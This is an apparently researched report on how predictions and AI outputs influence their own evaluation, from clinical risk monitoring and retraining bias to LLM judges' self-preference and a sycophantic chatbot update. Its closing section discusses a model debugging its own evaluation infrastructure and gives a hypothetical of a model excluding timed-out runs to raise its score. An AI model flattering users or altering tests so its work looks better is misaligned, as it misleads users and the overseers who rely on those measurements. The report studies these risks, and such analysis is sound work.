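A lender that approves certain applicants may attract more applicants like them, an effect that comparing the outcomes of individual loans would not detect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that alternates predictions over time. The lender could divide applicants into income bands, approve every other band, and swap the approved and rejected bands after every 1,000 applications. If approved bands repeatedly gain applicants relative to rejected ones, the approvals are probably responsible, since an ordinary trend is unlikely to reverse at every swap.

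In simulations without feedback, the test gave false alarms 0% to 20% of the time, depending on the setting, even though the significance threshold was 1%. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence than the threshold suggests. The test failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. A gradual shift of applicants from one band to another during a trial can also cause errors.

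The test also became less sensitive when a deployed model handled some of the cases and had already pushed the mix of cases towards a stable state. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the test must run before the mix stops changing, because little is left to detect after that.

### Withholding outputs and staggering deployment

An organisation can also compare cases with and without the system's outputs. It can withhold them from a random group, or deploy the system at different sites in random order. The main designs answer different questions:

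| Design | What it identifies | Main cost | When it is hardest to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Effects of small changes to current predictions | Slightly worse predictions; many cases needed | A small change could alter urgent treatment |
| Random predictions | Effects of replacing one prediction with another | Many wrong predictions | A wrong prediction could cause serious harm |
| Withheld outputs | Outcomes without the system, and its overall effect | The withheld group loses any benefit | The system gives proven, urgent help |
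| Staggered deployment | Effect of introducing the system at a whole site | Few independent sites; changes over time | Waiting is dangerous and every site could start now |

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies retraining medical risk scores by withholding them from some patients. These patients, called the holdout set, receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk that a new score should predict. Untreated patients who received a score are not a substitute, because the score may be why they went untreated.

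A larger holdout set improves the next score but leaves more patients without the current one. Suppose there are 100,000 patients, going without a score does a patient one unit of harm, and a score trained on *n* patients makes errors that do each of the others 10/*n* units of harm. Withholding scores from 100 patients causes 100 + 9,990 = 10,090 units of harm in total. Withholding them from 10,000 causes the same total, 10,000 + 90, while withholding them from 1,000 causes only 1,000 + 990 = 1,990.

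Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with repeated updates and some simplifying assumptions, the total cost can grow as slowly as the population size to the power of two-thirds. A population 1,000 times larger would then have about 100 times the total cost, or a tenth of the cost per person. They argue that omitting a holdout set would be unethical in many settings, because the alternatives eventually give everyone inaccurate scores.

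However, a holdout set can seriously harm the patients in it even when the average harm across all patients is low. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two systems. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the following year, and doctors consider its scores alongside much other information. They think withholding these scores could be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes, and they consider withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. Their argument about sepsis assumes that the alerts are accurate enough to help.

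Clinical trials are usually justified by equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that this justification may apply when a hospital first introduces a score, but not once the score has proved useful. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the retrained score. Randomising whole hospitals or regions gives neighbouring patients the same care, but care then differs between places.

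Staggered deployment may be easier to accept because every site eventually receives the system. Researchers in Wales used this design, known as a stepped-wedge trial, to evaluate a model of emergency admissions. But patients at the same site tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. A simpler trial that randomises hospitals with 500 patients each needs about six times as many patients as one that randomises individuals, if differences between hospitals account for 1% of the variation in outcomes. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 12% with 80% power would then take about 23,000 patients, or 46 hospitals, in each group. A staggered design can reduce this number by also comparing each hospital with itself before deployment, but the analysis must then separate the system's effect from other changes over time.

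### Spillover between cases

In the earlier spillover example, a person's own prediction had an effect of 0.5 per unit and her neighbours' predictions added 0.3, for a full effect of 0.8. An experiment that adds independent noise to each person's prediction would measure only the 0.5, because a person's noise is unrelated to her neighbours' noise. An experiment with random predictions would also give 0.5, since people in both groups have similar neighbours on average.

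Spillover also causes a problem when outputs are withheld. Suppose the system raises the prediction by one unit for everyone except a random 10%. People in the withheld group still gain 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 through their neighbours, so their outcomes no longer show what would happen without the system. A hospital could have the same problem if doctors learned from scored patients which symptoms to take seriously and then treated unscored patients differently.

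Randomising whole sites can recover the full effect of 0.8 if everyone's neighbours belong to the same site. If 20% of each person's neighbours belong to other sites, the comparison captures only 80% of the spillover and gives 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74. Adding noise can also capture spillover if everyone in a group receives the same random number, but this may make the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 groups of 100 people and a correlation of 0.1 between members' natural scores, the standard error in the original noise example would rise from 0.03 to 0.10.

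Shared training data can cause spillover even between people who never interact. A company may randomly assign users to an old or a new recommendation algorithm but train both on everyone's clicks. Each algorithm then learns from the other's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Suppose the two algorithms are equally good apart from the data they generate. If everyone used the new algorithm, its data would raise engagement by 4 points. If everyone used the old one, its data would raise engagement by 2 points, so the true difference is 2 points. When each algorithm serves half of the users and both train on all the data, both gain 3 points and the experiment finds no difference.

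Training each algorithm only on its own users' data stops the sharing, but each then has half as much data as it would after full deployment. If the gains halve too, the measured difference is 1 point. Assigning whole groups of similar users to one algorithm may do better. If 80% of the useful data comes from within a user's own group, the measured difference is 1.6 points. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely isolating the two experimental groups would remove the bias but is often infeasible.

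Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary experiment exaggerated an algorithm's take-up rate almost tenfold. Separating the training data, separating both users and items, and assigning similar users in groups all reduced the bias. Grouping users reduced it least in the main comparison and gave less precise estimates.

A real experiment that promoted recent content in some countries also showed signs of spillover. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher where users watched more of the same content as users in the countries with it. Data from the countries with the promotion probably changed recommendations elsewhere, but countries with similar tastes might also have followed similar trends for other reasons.

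Switching all users back and forth between the two algorithms avoids spillover within each period. But data from one period can still influence the next, so the company would have to separate the training data or wait for the earlier influence to fade.

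## How can a risk predictor be monitored when acting on its warnings changes the outcome?

Researchers have studied monitoring under feedback most closely in medicine. Suppose a hospital's risk predictor flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 40% risk of a serious complication without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients have the complication. An analyst who compares the predicted 40% with the observed 20% wrongly concludes that the predictor badly overestimates risk.

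An overconfident predictor could produce the same record. If the patients' true risk had been 20% and the treatment had done nothing, 20 of them would have had the complication. The record also changes with the doctors' behaviour. If they treat only half of the flagged patients, there are 30 complications, so as doctors come to trust the predictor and treat more of the patients it flags, it appears to become steadily less accurate even though it hasn't changed.

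Measures of ranking have the same weakness. The usual one is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the complication received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. If the example also includes 100 unflagged patients with a 10% risk, the AUC is 0.70 when nobody acts on the warnings. It falls to 0.60 when doctors treat all the flagged patients, because treatment brings their risk closer to that of the unflagged patients.

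### When a harmful predictor looks accurate

A warning can also lead doctors to withhold care, as in the forecasts of death that Fybish and Susnjak describe. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predicted survival, so they lose the therapy, but they are the patients it would have helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

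Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the slow-growing group is unchanged, but only 20 of the fast-growing group survive. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

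van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in the AUC indicates harm:

| Who receives treatment after deployment | Who received it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

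These results assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals fit that description, so the table is more useful as a warning against relying on the AUC alone than as a diagnostic tool. But the harmful cases do not require extreme conditions. In the paper's simulations, harm could occur even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

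In the radiotherapy example, by contrast, a calibration check would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This seems too strong, because stopping an ineffective therapy would still spare patients its side effects. But stable calibration is not evidence that a model has improved the outcome it predicts.

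### Monitoring the risk under standard care

A monitor needs to define which risk the predictor is supposed to estimate. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, use the example of TREWS, a system that estimates a patient's probability of septic shock under standard care alone. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and more often. Feng and colleagues call such treatments confounding medical interventions, because they alter the outcome the system was meant to predict. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient under standard care alone.

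One alternative is to monitor only untreated patients, comparing those who received the same predicted risk, as Feng and colleagues do. This comparison can detect a decline in the predictor's performance under either of two assumptions. The overall error rate among untreated patients is misleading, because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the system more or less.

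One assumption that makes monitoring possible is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen under standard care. Suppose doctors treat 70 of 100 patients who have a predicted 40% risk of a complication and leave the other 30 on standard care. If the prediction is accurate and the choice is unrelated to the patients' prospects, about 12 of those 30 will have the complication, matching the predicted 40%. If doctors also consider other recorded factors, such as age, the monitor can compare patients who match on those as well.

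Doctors may instead pick out the sickest patients by signs that nobody records. Among patients with the same prediction, the untreated might then have a risk of only 25% when the risk for the whole group is 40%. The monitor can still detect a change if this gap of 15 percentage points stays constant, an assumption that Feng and colleagues call time-constant selection bias. A rise from 25% to 35% among the untreated would then mean a rise from 40% to 50% in the whole group. The assumption could fail if doctors began to distrust the predictor and relied more on the unrecorded signs.

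### A control chart for untreated patients

Feng and colleagues track these comparisons with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, the chart adds up each untreated patient's outcome (1 for a complication, 0 for none) minus the predicted risk. At a predicted risk of 40%, a complication adds 0.6 and its absence subtracts 0.4, so the contributions average zero if the prediction is right. If the true risk rises to 50%, they average 0.1, and the sum grows by about 10 over 100 patients, whereas chance alone would typically move it by about 5.

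Nobody knows in advance when a decline will begin, so the chart calculates the sum from every possible starting date and keeps the largest. Feng and colleagues simulate outcomes for a predictor whose performance does not change, then set the alarm limit so that only a given share of the simulations, such as 10%, would cross it at any time during the monitoring period. The method also allows for uncertainty about how well the predictor performed at the start. If developers keep retraining the model, they must use different patients for retraining and monitoring.

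In simulations, the false alarm rate was too high when the initial sample was small but approached the intended 10% as the sample grew. A simpler chart of the overall error rate raised far more false alarms when doctors' trust in the model changed. After a large simulated change in risk, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, often because the model had already recovered.

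Heavy reliance on a risk predictor can hide a decline in its accuracy. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. A change in risk concentrated among high-risk patients then took much longer to detect, because few of those patients remained untreated. The doctors' trust made little difference when the change also affected low-risk patients. Feng and colleagues suggest withholding recommendations for some randomly chosen patients where this is ethical.

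They also applied the chart to records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019, with a false alarm rate of 20%. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital had altered its use of anti-nausea drugs, and different kinds of patients were having surgery, so the chart could not identify the cause.

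When the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, its AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63 and the chart detected no change in calibration. But monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change, so the two charts are not directly comparable. The analysis also used real clinical data retrospectively, from patients whose doctors had not seen the model's predictions, so it did not test how the chart performs when predictions influence treatment.

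### What should trigger an alarm?

A later paper turns from how to correct for treatment to what a monitor should measure. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. It gives one risk for a patient who has a follow-up appointment after five days and another for the same patient without one. They compare three criteria:

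| Criterion | Assumptions if treatment is random | Assumptions under ordinary care | Speed in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a threshold | Overlap | Overlap and conditional exchangeability | Usually slower |
| Predictive values stay above a threshold in each chosen subgroup | Overlap | Overlap and conditional exchangeability | Usually slower; sometimes faster than the average |
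| Predicted risks are not overconfident in any subgroup | None beyond randomisation | Conditional exchangeability | Consistently fastest of the three |

The predictive values are the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who are, and the share of patients predicted not to be readmitted who are not. Both describe what would happen if every patient received the same option. To estimate them, the monitor gives extra weight to patients who received an option that was rare among similar patients. If only 20% of similar patients go without follow-up, each of them counts as five patients. If only 2% do, each counts as 50, and a single readmission can change the estimate considerably. An accurate model makes this problem worse because doctors who trust it will treat similar patients the same way.

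Under ordinary care, these weights must also come from a preliminary study of how doctors respond to the model. The overconfidence criterion needs neither the study nor the weights. It compares each patient's outcome with the risk the model predicted for the option she received. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a group with a predicted risk of 80% must have an actual risk of at least 78%, and a group with a predicted risk of 10% must have an actual risk of at most 12%. But the criterion ignores underconfidence, so a group with a predicted risk of 60% and an actual risk of 90% would not raise an alarm.

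Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of performance decline, each beginning after 500 patients. They varied the size of the decline, which patients it affected, and whether it concerned the predictions with or without follow-up. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the overconfidence criterion detected decline most reliably. An uncorrected chart was the fastest when performance declined for all patients, partly because the treatment prompted by the model had already lowered the apparent accuracy, but it was among the slowest in other cases.

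Randomising treatment sped up detection when the predictions for patients with follow-up declined, because few patients received follow-up under ordinary care, but it slowed detection when the predictions for patients without follow-up declined. For the overconfidence criterion, randomised and ordinary-care data gave similar results, so Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to monitor this model under ordinary care. However, the doctors' decisions in their simulation depended only on the model's predictions, which guaranteed conditional exchangeability, whereas real doctors also respond to what they see at the bedside.

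Besides changing treatment, a prediction can influence the decision that defines the outcome. Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model had classified her as high-risk. Adjusting for follow-up appointments would not remove this effect.

### Retraining on outcomes that the predictor has changed

If a hospital's model predicts a 40% event rate but the hospital observes 20%, it may retrain the model on the new outcomes. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* how this can undo the model's benefits. Suppose a score correctly identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors stop prescribing it to high-risk patients. A new model that relates the original prescriptions to the later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger. If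 the hospital replaces the old score with the new model's score, doctors may start prescribing the drug again.

Repeated retraining can make the predictions alternate. If doctors treat the patients in the opening example only when their score exceeds 30%, a score of 40% leads to treatment and a 20% complication rate. Retraining then lowers the score to 20%, so doctors stop treating, the complication rate returns to 40%, and the next retraining raises the score to 40% again. Liley and colleagues prove that such oscillations can persist even when doctors respond smoothly to the score, if they respond strongly enough.

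With a weaker response, the scores settle at a stable value, as the delivery forecasts did. If the untreated risk is 40% and each additional percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point, the score settles at 26.7%. This score correctly predicts the risk under the treatment it prompts, but it understates the untreated risk. Liley and colleagues show that it also need not lead to the best use of limited treatment.

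They also construct a case in which a better training method produces a score that performs worse, because the earlier score has changed the data. A hospital could therefore reject a real improvement. The holdout sets discussed earlier avoid this problem. A hospital could also keep the old score in use, let doctors act on it, and calculate a new score for the risk that remains. In a simplified model, this can gradually bring all patients to the same level of risk, but it can also produce chaotic predictions and may require ever more treatment.

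### Repeated regression and selective labels

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, propose a correction that does not require withholding a system's help from patients. They aim to estimate the risk a patient would face if the system were switched off. This can differ from the risk without treatment, since doctors would still treat some patients on their own judgement. Boeken and colleagues prove that features and outcomes from one deployment are not enough to identify the risk with the system off without further assumptions.

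The missing information is what doctors would have done without the warning. A hospital can obtain it by asking them to write down their intended treatment before they see the prediction. Suppose that after seeing the warning, doctors treat 80 of the 100 patients flagged at 40%. Sixteen of the treated patients and eight of the untreated ones have the complication, so ordinary retraining would lower the predicted risk to 24%. Before seeing the warning, the doctors had intended to treat only 25 of them. Repeated regression then has three steps:

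1. Estimate the risk from the patients' features and actual treatment. Here it is 20% with treatment and 40% without.
2. Use this estimate to assign each patient a risk under the intended treatment.
3. Fit these assigned risks to the features alone. The result is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%.

The method requires the system to affect the outcome only through recorded variables. If a warning also leads nurses to check on a patient more often and nobody records this, the estimate will be wrong. The hospital must also record anything else that affects both treatment and outcome, and doctors' stated intentions must match what they would have done. The same idea can be used in reverse before deployment, when one doctor sees the prediction and records a treatment plan while another treats the patient without seeing the prediction.

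The same two regressions can correct for selective labels, which arise when decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. Suppose a hospital tests only some of its 1,000 unflagged patients for an infection. Doctors test 100 of the 200 patients with a fever and find 20 infections, and test 80 of the 800 without a fever and find four. The rate among tested patients is 24/180, or 13%. Applying the 20% rate to all patients with a fever and the 5% rate to all those without gives 80 infections, or 8%. This estimate is correct if testing is unrelated to infection among patients with the same fever status, and it couldn't be made if doctors never tested patients without a fever.

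Boeken and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. In their example, deploying a system reduced the average rate of a bad outcome from 1/2 to a reported 1/33, and ordinary retraining returned it to 1/2. (The paper's formula implies that the rate fell only to about 0.22, but retraining still reverses the improvement.) The method predicted that harm before anyone deployed the retrained model, and its corrected model avoided the harm.

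### Monitoring benefit, and the regulators' position

Even a correct estimate of a predictor's accuracy does not show whether using the predictor benefits patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Where that is impractical, a hospital could compare patients just above and just below the threshold for treatment. Models that keep learning complicate this comparison, because one patient's outcome can change the model and therefore a later patient's treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a version of the threshold method for such models and tests it in simulations of cardiovascular care.

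Regulators have begun to ask for more evidence of how AI devices perform after deployment. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. It asked how hospitals detect declining performance, what should trigger a closer review, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance. It did not directly ask how to judge a prediction after treatment has changed the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues had criticised earlier FDA and European documents for concentrating on predictive performance.

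In August 2026, the FDA (2026) sought comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring errors would then be more serious, since a harmful device could reach patients and appear to perform well. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and sets no requirements. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments.

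Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has also commissioned infrastructure for monitoring AI devices in use. More than 1,600 authorised devices are available, and regulators have had no central way to follow their performance. If the new system collects only predictions and outcomes, it will be unable to distinguish a correct warning that led to effective treatment from an overconfident one. To do so, it would also need to record who saw each warning and what treatment followed.

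## What happens when an AI system influences the people, models or tools that grade it?

A hospital's warning can change what happens to the patient, whereas a chatbot that influences its grader changes only the recorded grade, not the quality of its answer. This should make the problem easier, because an assessor can ask someone else to grade the same answer. But it is hard to find a grader that the system has not influenced and that does not share its mistakes.

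### An experiment with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara report a preregistered experiment (they recorded their hypotheses in advance) in which 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose which of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal, applied to each excerpt. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

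A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them as a list of suggested tags, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the last saw them already highlighted in the answer form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also applied:

| Workers who had to choose a label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
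|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Under the earlier rater formula, the first row means groups adopted about 68% to 78% of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the AI's labels that the workers also applied, and recall is the share of the workers' labels that the AI found. Suppose the AI applies a label to 20 excerpts, the workers apply it to 10, and both apply it to 6. Precision is 0.30, recall is 0.60, and F1 is 2 × 0.30 × 0.60/(0.30 + 0.60) = 0.40. If the workers see the AI's choices and add the label to 8 more of its 20 excerpts, F1 rises to 0.74, although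 the AI's labels have not changed.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, scored 0.44 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions instead of GPT-4's.

Nothing in the workers' behaviour would have alerted an assessor. With suggestions, they took no less time than without them, reported more confidence in their answers, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often.

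The experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. The unaided workers may have missed 15 genuine cases, or the aided workers may have accepted a looser definition from GPT-4. The task is subjective, unaided workers often disagreed with each other, and there are no independent labels to compare against. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided workers, but this is consistent with both explanations. A follow-up could include some deliberately absurd suggestions and count how many the workers accept.

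Even if the suggestions improved the labels, a score of 0.79 does not measure how often GPT-4 agrees with people who label without suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that domain experts might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers did.

### User approval as a grade

Companies also grade chatbots by whether users like the answers. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

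User approval had also been part of the testing before release. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of users. The results looked good, as did most of the automated evaluations. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

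Assigning users to versions at random removes confounding, so an A/B test can correctly measure a new version's effect on approval. But approval may rise while quality falls. Suppose users approve of 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. If the old version is right 70% of the time, its approval rate is 68%. The new version is right only 60% of the time, but its flattery raises approval by 15 percentage points for correct and incorrect answers alike, so its approval rate is 79%. A larger test would measure this 11-point rise more precisely, but it would not show that accuracy had fallen.

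OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the model's flattery. The update combined several changes, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The A/B test had the same weakness either way, because it would have favoured a flattering model regardless of the cause.

People can rate skin lesions without seeing the AI's label, but users have to read an answer to rate it. The alternative is to measure sycophancy separately. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help where bad advice eventually disappoints the user, but not where the user never finds out that the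 advice was bad.

### Do AI judges favour their relatives?

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models showed this effect, which ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

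A good model may be right to prefer its own answers, so it is important to compare its rankings with other judges' rankings of the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also rated it the best model overall. Those judges placed Claude's answers at about position 2.0 on average, so the comparison could show a bias of at most about one position, and the measured bias of 0.97 is close to that limit.

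Judges may also favour models from the same family, meaning models that share a developer and much of their training. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four open-weight families and letting no model judge its own answers. They compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Support from a same-family judge was between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points higher across the four families, and 7.6 points higher for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

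Familiarity may partly explain this preference. On average, the judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in an answer from its own family as to one in an answer from another family. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference.

Model judges often favour their own answers or those of their model family, but not always. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in models that judge images and text, and signs of preference within families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. These results don't show which judge is right about a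 particular answer. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing their models' rankings with physicians' judgements, so it remains possible that some models ranked their own answers higher because they had information that the others lacked.

### Agreement among judges

A common response is to use a panel of judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94% of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question but are still right 80% of the time.

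AI judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, a panel of *k* judges carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful but well short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

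Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT, Claude and Grok models were 91% to 93% accurate but tended to make mistakes on the same questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. These shared errors can also distort comparisons between systems. In up to 28% of simulated comparisons, the difference between two sets of answers was statistically significant when every vote was treated as separate evidence, but not when each question was treated as one observation.

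### Shared causes and direct influence

Two different causal structures can make a judge too generous. The AI and the judge may have learned the same mistake:

shared training → AI's answer
shared training → judge's verdict

Or some feature of the answer other than its quality may sway the judge:

answer's style, length or label → judge's verdict

Direct influence on the judge is feedback in the sense used here, because the system's output affects the signal. A mistake the judge shares with the system is confounding instead, because the judge would hold the same belief if it had never seen the answer. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the answer in a neutral style can remove direct influence but leaves a shared mistake in place. A judge with different training may not share the mistake, but a confident tone might sway it just as easily. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked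 1.31 places higher on average, although longer answers may also have been more complete.

An assessor could use two small experiments to distinguish a shared mistake from direct influence. To test for a shared mistake, the assessor has the judge answer the question before seeing the AI's answer. To test for direct influence, the assessor has another model rewrite the AI's answer without changing its content, then checks whether the judge's verdict changes.

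In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task that removes writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's choices on a seven-point scale. With no author shown, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges whose scores varied little. For every quality those two rated, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. An analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference. The researchers then labelled each set of choices as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points compared with the other label, whoever had made the choices. Since the choices were the same under both labels, this is direct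 influence.

When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, by contrast, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. The results may differ because real names carry reputations, or because ranking eight answers side by side differs from scoring one at a time. Either way, most of the self-preference in the medical study was present with the names hidden, so hiding them is not enough to eliminate it.

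### When a model works on its own tests

An AI system can also affect its assessment by changing the tools used to grade it. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic states that it used the model "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledges that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Anthropic also warns that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

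Anthropic concluded that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6. It reasoned that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that testers had too little time, and cites Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the evaluation themselves.

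Anthropic's second reason is partly circular. If Opus 4.6 could have altered the tests, a reassuring result from them is weaker evidence that it had no motive to do so. But evidence from earlier models and external testers does not depend on code that Opus 4.6 repaired. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* also argues that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine its alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks, though this argument will weaken as models improve.

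A model can distort its own score without bad intentions. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 test problems and runs out of time on 20. If it excludes the timed-out runs as a fix to the test, its score rises from 60% to 75%. A hurried engineer might accept the change as a reasonable way to handle technical failures.

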